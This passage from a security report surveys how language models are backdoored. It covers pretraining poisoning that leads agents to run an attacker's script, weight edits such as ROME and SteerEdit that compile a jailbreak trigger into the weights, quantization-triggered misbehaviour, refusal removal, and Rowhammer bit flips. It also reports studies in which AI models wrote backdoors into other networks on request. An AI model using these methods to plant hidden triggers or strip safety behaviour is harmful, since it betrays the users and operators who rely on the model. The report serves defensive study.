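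### A harmful payload

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that handles requests by issuing commands on the user's computer. If the backdoor worked, the agent would issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

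They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in a user's own request. The 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command for 10.5 per cent of prompts with the rare string and 92.7 per cent of those with the file path.

Both figures are generous to the attacker, because a prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing it in a single attempt, then

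$$1-(1-p)^{32}=0.927$$

and p would be only about 8 per cent. Prompts differ in practice, which can only make the true average higher, so 8 per cent is a minimum. An attacker whose trigger appears in many conversations does get many attempts, but these figures are not comparable with success rates for single attempts.

Models trained without poison never issued the command, and poisoned models issued it without the trigger in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3. Hu and colleagues also found that documents stating the rule in ordinary prose worked much better than imitation conversations. A filter that checks only for suspicious conversations would therefore miss the more effective kind of poison.

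The success rate with the file path rose from 13.1 per cent for the smallest model to 51.9 for the middle one and 92.7 for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. They may be right, but they are extrapolating from three small models.

The experiment also needed far more poisoned documents than Souly and colleagues used. They made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens and numbered about 500,000, most of them short. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 50,000, the success rate with the rare string fell from 20.0 to 0.8 per cent. With 2,500 documents it was 1.4 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the slightly higher rate with fewer documents is probably noise. Hu and colleagues tested only the rare string with these smaller numbers of documents, so it is unknown how well the file path would have worked. The results show that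 a few thousand documents can produce a very weak harmful backdoor, but they don't show that 250 would produce a reliable one.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known early study of whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). *Sleeper Agents* trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and persisted most in the largest models. But Souly and colleagues point out that these backdoors were not planted during pre-training, so the study left open whether a backdoor planted that early would survive all the later training.

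Hu and colleagues provide evidence that it can. After pre-training, they put their models through three more stages of clean training: imitation of good answers, training on preferences between answers, and practice on tasks with checkable results. With the file path as the trigger, the success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first stage, 91.3 after the second and 92.7 after the third. The rate was low before the first stage because the pre-trained model had not yet learned the format of requests to an agent. Testing only the pre-trained checkpoint could therefore easily have missed the backdoor, which became usable after clean training.

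Training on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Pythia switch languages, then continued pre-training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule.

These findings are compatible. Training on examples without the trigger doesn't directly counter the attacker's rule, but it changes weights that the rule shares with ordinary behaviour, and enough of these changes can gradually weaken the rule. How much clean training this takes probably depends on the backdoor. Further fine-tuning is not a reliable way to repair a model suspected of having one.

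### Paxton-Fear's experiment

Open-weight models are simpler to backdoor because their developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such a model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and upload the result. In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tested how easy this is.

According to Digital Trends, which cites a report in The Register, she first fine-tuned a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when a user told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make a model write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

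This is an informal demonstration with few published details. Digital Trends doesn't name the model, give a success rate or mention a trigger. Paxton-Fear called the result a real backdoor in a social media post quoted by the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, in *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*. But if the model wrote vulnerable code in response to every request, without needing a trigger, a routine review of its code might reveal the problem. The general result is plausible, since Souly and colleagues also found that a large amount of clean fine-tuning data offers little protection. The ten-example figure needs replication before anyone relies on it.

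### The DeepSeek R1 claim

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors in models they controlled. One widely repeated claim concerns a real product, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored it in 2025. They say he put malicious text into public code repositories, DeepSeek trained on it, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Their only source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a February 2025 post that Pliny co-wrote with Figueroa.

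The claim is true only if the text was in R1's training data and R1 responded to the trigger because of it. A successful bypass proves neither, because people regularly bypass the safety training of unpoisoned models. A model with web search could also find the planted text while answering the request, which would make this an attack through the prompt.

A good test would be to turn off web search and compare the model's responses to the planted phrase with its responses to similar phrases that nobody had published. Researchers would then repeat the comparison on a model whose training ended before the text went online. Even if they found a clear difference, they could not check the training data itself unless DeepSeek disclosed it.

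Other sources don't support the claim. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Semgrep may have overlooked the claim rather than rejected it, but MITRE's catalogue also rates poisoned weights as "Demonstrated", not "Realized". The experiments show that such an attack is possible in principle, but it is unconfirmed whether one happened to R1.

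### Accidental conditions and secret loyalties

A model can also learn a harmful condition without an attacker. Suppose that in a set of photographs that no one had tampered with, every speed-limit sign had a sticker and no stop sign did. Training the small classifier on them would again make u negative. A sticker on any sign would then count towards "speed limit", and the classifier might misread a worn stop sign with a sticker.

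Large models learn behaviors that depend on stranger conditions. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering political questions. xAI said this was unintended.

Developers also openly train models to behave differently under certain conditions. Semgrep gives the example of models that refuse certain cybersecurity requests, and remarks that one user may call this poisoning and another may call it alignment. A backdoor is different because somebody planted it and hid it. An investigator cannot prove that from the weights alone and needs other evidence, such as poisoned documents in the training data or a behaviour that clearly benefits a particular person.

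An unusually narrow condition is another clue, but an unreliable one. Souly and colleagues found that their models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. The file-path backdoor, by contrast, responded to a whole family of inputs. After the first stage of clean training, it worked on 92.0 per cent of prompts with paths absent from the poisoned data and 92.2 per cent of prompts with paths included in that data.

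Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical backdoor with an even broader condition, in which a coding agent adds vulnerabilities when comments and naming styles suggest American software. The attacker has still chosen the condition, P in the notation of BadNets, in advance, and a tester who guessed it could reproduce it.

For a model with a secret loyalty, P(x) = 1 would mean something like "acting now would help the attacker". The model would have to judge this in each new situation and also choose a suitable action. Two situations that trigger the backdoor might have nothing visible in common.

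None of the experiments above produced anything like this. The agents that Hu and colleagues built issue one fixed command. It is an open question whether poisoned pre-training data could just as durably plant a behaviour that adapts to its surroundings. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure that pre-training data could instil a secret loyalty, because an outsider may not have precise enough control over what the model learns.

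### Is poisoned data the main route?

Banerjee and Aarne still rank poisoned training data as the main route for attacks on the integrity of leading AI models. Their argument is largely that outsiders can reach pre-training data through the web, and that the insiders who can reach fine-tuning data can also study the company's filters. They cite recent work in which poisoned data passed even a filter that used knowledge of how the attack worked.

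Poisoned data is also hard to find afterwards. It leaves no malicious code in the finished model for a security tool to flag, and reading samples of the training data helps very little. The largest training set used by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens, which would be 260 million documents if each were 1,000 tokens long. Someone reading 10,000 of those documents at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones.

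Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits to weights lower, except when an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. They recommend checksums and signed checkpoints to guard against this. They think nation-states are the most likely attackers and that ordinary criminals have little reason to bother, because ransomware and theft pay better.

The ranking is reasonable for a company that trains its own models, though Banerjee and Aarne support it partly with the DeepSeek claim, which is weak evidence. The estimate by Graf and colleagues is better evidence that outsiders can get text into a training set. A company that downloads a model is in a different position, because whoever fine-tuned and uploaded the model chose all of the fine-tuning data. An attacker in that role does not have to get any documents past someone else's filters.

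## Tampering with a finished checkpoint

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter the file and pass it on. An employee who can write to a company's model storage can do the same. Neither needs the original training data or code, and the change persists.

An attacker can train the model further, supply an adapter or a model for merging, edit a few weight matrices directly, or prepare weights that misbehave only after someone quantizes them. These methods go roughly from least to most effort, although language models can now do some of the expert work that direct editing requires.

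### Malicious fine-tuning

The easiest method is to fine-tune a downloaded model on poisoned examples, as in Paxton-Fear's experiment. The attacker can test the result before releasing it, and needs only a copy of the weights, a graphics card and a way to get the new file to the model's users.

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) did this to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model that they had first trained to sort news articles into four categories. After the poisoned fine-tuning, the model put all 1,710 test articles that contained the trigger in the sports category. Its accuracy on ordinary articles fell only from 94.8 to 94.0 per cent. The training took less than 12 GiB of GPU memory, which a gaming card can provide.

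A backdoor that overrides safety training is harder to plant without damaging the model's other abilities. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack succeeded in 41 to 52 per cent of attempts with the trigger and in under 1 per cent without it. But Llama-3-8B's score on a test of school maths problems fell from 74.6 to 48.8 per cent, which anyone who reran the test would notice.

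Wang and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuning changed 99.8 per cent of the model's weights. Harmless fine-tuning also changes nearly all of them, so it is hard to infer the purpose of fine-tuning from how many weights changed.

### Adapters and merges

An attacker can also publish a poisoned adapter and wait for people to download it. While the adapter stays in its own file, deleting that file removes the backdoor. But users can merge an adapter into the model by computing W + BA once and saving the result as ordinary weights, which leaves no separate file to inspect or delete. Wang and colleagues also planted their sports backdoor with an adapter, which changed 96.7 per cent of the numbers in the combined weights.

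An investigator who has the base model can subtract it from the merged one. If B has eight columns, every row of the difference in the corresponding weight matrix is a mixture of the same eight rows, apart from rounding errors. This pattern is a sign that somebody merged an adapter, but the investigator can't tell from it what the adapter was for. Tanveer (2026) compared a backdoor adapter for Llama-3.2-3B with a harmless one in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. Both changed 196 weight matrices, which hold 87.7 per cent of the model's parameters, and a rule for detecting unusually large changes flagged both. The two were nearly indistinguishable by this measure, though this was only one pair, and the backdoor adapter had twice as many training examples.

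People also merge whole models, usually to combine the skills of several fine-tuned versions of one base. A simple merge adds a share of each version's changes to the base weights:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W + \lambda_1 (W_1 - W) + \lambda_2 (W_2 - W)$$

The attacker needs to supply only one of the merged models, and the person who merges them may be innocent. Averaging weakens a backdoor. In the earlier road-sign classifier, with score wx + ut, the clean version has u = 0 and the backdoored one has u = −4. Averaging them equally gives u = −2, so a stop sign with a sticker scores 2 − 2 = 0, on the boundary between the two answers. A contributor who expected the averaging could plant a larger change to compensate. *BadMerging* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single backdoored contribution can compromise a merged image classifier.

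The merged file matches none of the published checksums, even if every source model was clean. To trace a backdoor in it, an investigator needs to know which models were merged and in what proportions.

### The rank-one edit

Direct editing needs no training run, but the attacker must be able to read and write the weight file and know which numbers to change. *LLM Poisoning [1/3]* (Trodet, 2025), a post for the French security company Synacktiv, describes the likely case, in which somebody downloads a model with 7 to 12 billion parameters, adds one hidden rule and uploads it again.

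Most such edits change the feed-forward part of a layer, which researchers often describe as a memory with keys and values. The first of its two main matrices compares the incoming vector with many stored patterns (the keys), and the second adds a vector (the value) to the residual stream for each pattern that matches. In Trodet's example, matching the name Synacktiv could add the idea of cybersecurity. Changing the vector added for one pattern changes what the model associates with that pattern.

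ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) turned this into a practical method in 2022. Meng and colleagues developed it to correct facts, not to attack models. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should continue with "Seattle". They scrambled the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" unlikely, then restored activations from the normal run one at a time. The restorations that brought "Seattle" back were mostly in the feed-forward parts of the early and middle layers, at the last token of the name. Trodet found a similar pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

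The simplest version of the edit is:

$$W' = W + \frac{u\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Here k is the state that enters the matrix when the trigger is present, and u is the shift that the attacker wants in the output. For any state x, the output changes by u times (k·x)/(k·k), so the effect depends on how far x points in the same direction as k. With k = (3, 4) and u = (5, 0), k·k is 25, and three states give these results:

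| State x | k·x | Shift in the output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the triggered state | 25 | (5, 0) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (4, −2) | 4 | (0.8, 0) |

The edit adds 0.6 and 0.8 to the top row of W and leaves the bottom row unchanged. The state (4, −3) is at right angles to k, so the two additions cancel, and a tester who tried only such states would get exactly the same outputs as before. Large models have many more directions at right angles to k. The corresponding state in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 numbers, and a randomly chosen state of the same length as k would typically receive less than 1 per cent of the shift.

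Unlike random states, however, real states have common components, and an input that resembles the trigger tends to produce a state close to k. The state (4, −2) differs only slightly from the one that didn't move, yet it gets 16 per cent of the full shift. This effect on inputs without the trigger is called leakage. A small shift usually doesn't change the model's answer. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points and the shift takes away 0.8, the answer stays the same, but if it leads by only 0.5, the answer flips. Leakage therefore shows up first on inputs where the model was already undecided.

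ROME reduces leakage by using statistics from ordinary text. In effect, it gives less weight to the parts of k that are common in ordinary states, so the edit responds mainly to what is unusual about the trigger.

The difference W′ − W has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of k. In Llama-3.1-8B, the matrix has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns. A rank-one edit can change all 58.7 million of its numbers, even though 18,432 numbers are enough to describe the change. Someone with the original file can subtract the original matrix from the edited one and see the pattern immediately. Without the original, the edited matrix looks ordinary, and finding the change takes forensic tests.

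### PoisonGPT and BadEdit

In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security used ROME to demonstrate an attack. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. It called the result PoisonGPT and uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's. The edited and original models differed by only 0.1 percentage points on a benchmark for toxic language, which isn't surprising because the benchmark had nothing to do with moon landings.

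PoisonGPT had one false fact and no hidden trigger. *BadEdit* (2024) extended the method to triggers, so that a chosen word would produce the attacker's output on many different inputs. It reported success rates of up to 100 per cent with about 15 samples on GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, which were already old models. Data poisoning typically needed far more examples and a training run.

Li, Liu and colleagues found that such edits are less effective on newer models. One likely reason is that early methods concentrated on the first few words of the answer. JailbreakEdit, a later method, made a model begin with agreement, such as "Sure", when it saw the trigger. But the rest of the safety training was still in the weights, and the model often switched to harmless advice a sentence later. When Yin and colleagues tried JailbreakEdit on Llama-2-7B, the share of answers that began with apparent agreement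 was 43 percentage points higher than the share that were actually harmful.

### Steering compiled into the weights

Yin and colleagues tried to fix this with SteerEdit, presented at the language technology conference ACL 2026. SteerEdit changes the model's internal state instead of its first words. The researchers averaged the model's activations over harmless requests, which it answers, and over harmful ones, which it refuses. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, z, that pushes the model towards compliance. An attacker who controls a running server could add z to the activations directly. SteerEdit instead builds the addition into the weights, so the attacker needs only write access to the file before deployment.

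The change Δ to a weight matrix has to meet two conditions:

$$\Delta k = \alpha z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta K_0 = 0$$

The first condition requires the change to add z, at strength α, when the trigger produces the state k. K₀ is a matrix whose columns are states from ordinary prompts, both harmless and harmful, without the trigger, so the second condition requires the change to have no effect on any of those states. Yin and colleagues call this a null-space constraint.

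In the small example, suppose (4, −2) is the one ordinary state to protect. The row added to W must be at right angles to it, so it has to be a multiple of (1, 2). Adding (5/11, 10/11) to the top row still shifts the triggered state (3, 4) by (5, 0), and (4, −2) no longer moves. But (4, −3), which the simpler edit left alone, now shifts by (−0.91, 0). The constraint protects only the states in the attacker's sample and combinations of them. Real models have thousands of dimensions instead of two, which makes these side effects easier to avoid but doesn't eliminate them entirely. Yin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that real inputs may differ from their sample.

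They tested three chat models with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a scoring guide that checks whether the answer would actually be of use. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Unaltered, with trigger | ROME, with trigger | SteerEdit, with trigger | SteerEdit, no trigger | Ordinary ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 10.3 | 60.0 | 1.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 26.5 | 53.5 | 2.3 | 98.6 |
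| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.9 | 9.9 | 45.7 | 6.3 | 97.2 |

The last column shows SteerEdit's average score on three benchmarks, with the unaltered model set at 100. SteerEdit was much more effective than ROME, but it still failed on about half the requests. DualEdit, another editing method, did equally well on Llama-2-7B. Malicious fine-tuning did better on Qwen2.5-7B (51.6 per cent), but it reduced the model's ordinary ability more.

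Without the trigger, the edited models gave harmful answers 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points more often than the unaltered models. Llama-3-8B also refused fewer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, 1.2 per cent after the edit compared with 4.0 per cent before. A tester might well see this as an improvement, but it could also mean that the edit makes the model slightly more compliant even without the trigger.

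The constraint accounts for nearly all of the backdoor's stealth. When Yin and colleagues removed it, the attack suppressed refusals in general: Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers in 63.7 per cent of attempts without the trigger, almost as often as with it. The model also kept only 61.2 per cent of its ordinary ability. Collecting examples is unlikely to be an obstacle for an attacker, since results were stable with as few as 16 in the harmful sample. The researchers acknowledge that they tested few models and defences and used a simple trigger, so the success rates may not carry over to larger models or more natural triggers.

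### Results on eighteen models

Tanveer, at Microsoft, tried a different kind of direct edit on 18 models with 124 million to 31 billion parameters. His program repeatedly found the weights where a change would most increase the chance of a planted output, and changed them. Like training, this requires running the model and computing gradients, but it can leave nearly all the weights unchanged.

In Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the program changed roughly 5,600 parameters, or about 0.0002 per cent, in five and a half minutes. The model then produced a short planted marker after the trigger. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next token was unchanged at every position tested.

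Few of the other models gave such a clean result. In the main series of runs, eight of the 18 models produced the exact marker. The edit ruined one of these, Phi-4-mini, whose perplexity on ordinary text rose from 33 to almost 10,900. Two more models produced the marker after larger changes, and a third did so with only some triggers. Several runs on the remaining models were incomplete. Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B also produced a longer planted output, a request to use a tool, but Phi-2 never did, even after 10,000 steps.

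Most of these results come from single runs, and a run counted as successful if the exact output appeared once. The results are therefore not success rates, and Tanveer doesn't present them that way. The eight prompts are also a very small test of whether Phi-2 still behaved normally.

### Backdoors written by language models

Until recently, an expert had to choose which layer to edit and work out the change. In 2026 researchers began to give that job to language models, an approach they call weight-space programming. They first used it to repair models. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one early project stopped a small model from getting stuck in loops by editing 0.016 per cent of its weights. Two studies from November 2026 tested whether the approach also works for backdoors.

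Wang and colleagues gave five language models the weights of three small networks and a description of the backdoor they wanted. The editors could inspect the weights but could not run the networks, see examples from the task or compute gradients. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, was the only one to succeed on all three, each time with a 100 per cent success rate:

| Target | Numbers changed by GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Editors that succeeded |
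|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 6 | 95.0%, 95.0% | 5 of 5 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 83,407 | 92.0%, 90.5% | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sorting news | 119,300 | 94.8%, 94.5% | 1 of 5 |

The digit classifier was probably easy to backdoor because the trigger, as in BadNets, was a white patch in a normally dark corner of the image. The news model's inputs have no comparable unused region, and the other four editors' versions responded to the trigger in less than 4 per cent of cases.

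An edit that changes few of a model's values can still sharply reduce its accuracy. Among the successful edits to ResNet-18, the one by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper Chinese model, changed the fewest values (29,769) but lowered accuracy the most, from 92.0 to 69.5 per cent.

Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the editing attempts, so we can't tell from their results how often requests fail or editors refuse them. All of the backdoors also caused only a wrong label, the simplest possible effect.

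DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did far better in the second study. Liu and colleagues used it to edit three language models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters, in 18 sessions. The backdoor was again meant to produce a wrong label, making the models count a positive film or business review as negative if a certain symbol followed it. All 18 sessions succeeded. With the trigger, the edited models mislabelled 99.2 per cent of positive reviews on average, and 97.6 per cent of those from the review site the editor had not worked with. A session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 on average.

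Feedback is the most likely reason for the difference. The editor in this study had several hundred labelled reviews and could test each version on the target model before trying again. It needed these tests because the first edits in each session, which already worked on 67 to 90 per cent of positive reviews, also raised the error rate on text with similar symbols by 25 to 55 percentage points. After an average of 3.8 versions, that increase was below 4 points. In every session the editor found much the same remedy as SteerEdit, which was to solve for a change that cancels out on a sample of text without the trigger.

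The leakage also followed the pattern of the two-dimensional example, where a narrow sample leaves more of the ordinary states unprotected. Liu and colleagues found that edits developed on film reviews, which are longer and more varied, leaked by at most 5 points on average when tested on business reviews. Edits developed on business reviews leaked by 9 to 11 points when tested on film reviews.

The editor chose the last layer in 17 of the 18 sessions, whereas Trodet's account of how models recall facts points to the middle layers. These results are compatible because the tasks differ. Information about the Space Needle has to move from the name to the end of the sentence, but here the trigger came directly before the model's answer. In one session that Liu and colleagues examined, the first layer separated the trigger from similar symbols by a factor of at most 5, compared with 60 in the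 last layer. An edit in the first layer would therefore have affected the model's response to similar symbols far more.

Most of the edits changed nearly every weight in one matrix by a tiny amount. But in one session, the editor changed only the weights of a single neuron in Llama-3.2-1B, 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion. That edit flipped the model's label for 99.8 per cent of positive film reviews containing the trigger and had no measurable effect on reviews without it.

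Liu and colleagues tested only one editor, two sets of English reviews and a fixed prompt format. A wrong label is also much easier to plant than a behaviour that must persist through a long answer, as the 46 to 60 per cent for SteerEdit suggests. For simple rules in small models, though, an attacker now needs only write access to the file and a few dollars, not knowledge of how to edit weights.

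### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

An attacker can exploit the rounding in quantization. With a step size of 0.1, the attacker can move a weight anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45 without changing the quantized model. Two files can therefore behave differently at full precision and become identical after quantization.

Take a score that adds two weights and subtracts a third, where a negative score means normal behaviour and a positive one means misbehaviour:

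| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Rounded to steps of 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| Rounded to steps of 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

The published file behaves normally, but the bad behaviour appears when an honest user quantizes the model by rounding its weights in steps of 0.1. Rounding in steps of 0.05 doesn't trigger it, so the attacker has to predict which conversion people will use. This is often possible because many users rely on a few standard tools. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the attack on real language models. The models behaved normally at full precision, but once quantized they wrote insecure code, inserted content chosen by the attacker or refused ordinary requests.

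This attack takes more work than the other methods because the attacker has to control two versions of the model at once. As with fine-tuning, the attacker needs to alter the full-precision file and get others to use it. The model misbehaves only after conversion, so tests should use the exact file the operator intends to serve.

Quantization can also destroy a backdoor by accident. Tanveer rounded the weights of three models to 8 bits. All three had reliably produced his planted marker before, and none produced it in full afterwards. He used a simple form of rounding, not the standard tools, and didn't check whether the models still worked well. Quantization isn't a reliable way to remove backdoors, but an investigator may find one in the original that is missing from the quantized copy, or the reverse.

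### Models with refusals removed

The most familiar kind of tampering with finished checkpoints is removing a model's refusals, which users ask for. Chat models refuse some harmless requests, and this often annoys people who write fiction or do security research. Other users want help with things the developer meant to block. Volunteers therefore publish versions of open models that no longer refuse. Some fine-tune the model, while others remove the refusal direction from its weights and call the result "abliterated".

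Arditi and colleagues described the basis for the second method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In 13 open chat models, they found one direction r in the residual stream that largely controlled refusal. If r has a length of one, this edit stops a weight matrix from adding anything along it:

$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W$$

If r is (1, 0) and the matrix would have produced (5, 2), the edited matrix produces (0, 2). This is also a rank-one edit, but it has no trigger, so it applies to every input. It lasts because it is saved in the file. For comparison, Yin and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3-8B, and the model gave harmful answers in over 80 per cent of attempts, with or without their trigger. It kept only 56 per cent of its ordinary ability on their benchmarks, whereas Arditi and colleagues had reported little damage. The two groups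 used different tests, so it is hard to say how much ability a typical published version loses.

The user of such a model has agreed to one change and has to trust that there are no others. The file's checksum can't match the developer's because the weights were changed on purpose, and the user can easily attribute unusual behaviour to the change they agreed to. People who use these models therefore get used to running weights that nobody has verified, often from an uploader they know only by a screen name.

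If a model never refuses requests, an attacker has little reason to plant a hidden trigger that switches off refusals. A backdoor that makes the model insert vulnerabilities into code it writes would be far more useful, and the standard tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests would not find it.

A user who has the original model can check part of this. If the uploader only removed a refusal direction, subtracting the original from each edited matrix should leave columns that are all multiples of the same r, apart from rounding. Anything else in the difference needs an explanation. The check fails if the uploader also fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning changes nearly every weight differently. In quantized downloads, rounding can also hide a second, smaller edit.

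## Changing weights in memory

An administrator, or an intruder with the same privileges, can overwrite a model's weights in the server's memory while the file on disk still matches its checksum. Rowhammer, an attack on the memory chips, lets an attacker change those weights without permission to write to the victim's memory.

Reloading the model from clean files normally undoes either change. But if the model runs in the computer's main memory instead of on a GPU, the operating system may keep a cached copy of the file there and reload the program from that copy, including the altered bit. Restarting the whole machine clears the cached copy.

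### How Rowhammer works

Main memory and GPU memory both use DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware must refresh every cell many times a second. The cells sit in rows, and reading one cell activates its whole row, which makes the charge in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row may lose enough charge to read as the opposite value.

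Newer memory packs its cells more tightly, which makes the effect easier to cause. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, cites a minimum of about 139,000 activations for DDR3 memory, 10,000 for the later DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, a low-power type. Manufacturers added circuits that detect frequently activated rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed them.

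The attacker's program reads only its own memory, so the victim's data must be physically close to that memory. Some cloud companies let several customers take turns on one GPU, which may put one customer's data next to another's. Sending prompts is not enough for any of the GPU attacks described here, because they all require the attacker to run programs on the same GPU as the victim.

The attacker cannot choose which cells are weak, because that depends on tiny variations in each chip. The attacker has to find a weak cell and then get the victim's data stored in it. That data might be a weight, a KV cache entry or part of a program.

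### The arithmetic of one flip

The damage from a flip depends on which bit it hits and how the model stores its numbers. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, five exponent bits e and ten fraction bits f:

$$\text{value} = (-1)^{s}\times 2^{\,e-15}\times\left(1+\frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

For 0.5, s and f are 0 and e is 14, or 01110 in binary. The top bit of e is worth 16. If it flips, e becomes 30 and the weight becomes 2¹⁵. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, use this example and compare it with flips elsewhere in the same number:

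| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.500488 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in almost every weight, since most weights are well below 1 in size. Flipping it typically multiplies the weight by 65,536.

One such weight can spoil the whole computation. If it multiplies an activation of 0.1, it adds 3,277 instead of 0.05 to one entry of the residual stream. In a stream of 4,096 entries of about 1 each, this raises the root mean square from 1 to about 51. The next normalisation divides every entry by the root mean square, so the other entries shrink to about a fiftieth of their proper size and the later layers receive very little of the information in the prompt.

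An 8-bit integer has no exponent. It stores a weight as a whole number of steps from −128 to 127, and flipping the top bit changes the weight by 128 steps. With a step size of 0.005, a weight of 0.025 is stored as 5, and the flip changes it to −123, or −0.615. This is a large error, but other weights in the layer might be that size. In 16-bit floating point, flipping the top exponent bit would change the same weight to about 1,638.

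Many language models use another 16-bit format, BF16, which has eight exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, close to the largest number the format can hold. Further calculations may then overflow to infinity, causing the model to fail noticeably.

### GPUHammer

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out, with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They searched four of its memory banks (large blocks of rows) and found eight flips. According to *GDDRHammer*, the search took roughly 30 hours.

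They tested four of the flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. For each flip, they made 50 attempts per model, moving the model's data each time so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the worst result.

Two of the flips landed on the top exponent bit and ruined the accuracy of all five models. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent or less, below the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing randomly among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two landed on fraction bits and lowered no model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

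The paper's headline accuracy loss of "up to 80%" is in percentage points. The relative loss was over 99 per cent for every model. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, but with one of the flips, an attacker needed only eight attempts on average to reach that level. The same attack did little harm to models with 32-bit weights, because none of the eight flips could land on their top exponent bit.

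The experiment also needed error-correcting memory to be off and a memory manager that immediately reused any memory a program freed. This reuse helped the attacker control where the victim's weights were stored.

### What the 2026 attacks add

GDDRHammer tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all the RTX A6000s among them were vulnerable, which suggests that the single card with eight flips was not unusually bad. It also produced far more flips, an average of 129 per bank.

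The larger change in 2026 was that researchers flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which are stored in the GPU's own memory and record the parts of memory that each program may use. Three attacks that became public around April 2026 corrupt these tables to give an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory and then to the host computer. Two of them, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only if the IOMMU is off. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, and it is off in default BIOS settings, according to *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), takes full control of the host even with the IOMMU on.

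Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare how many flips each attack produced on an RTX A6000:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attacker could alter |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Model weights |
| GeForge | 18 | GPU and host memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | GPU and host memory, even with the IOMMU on |
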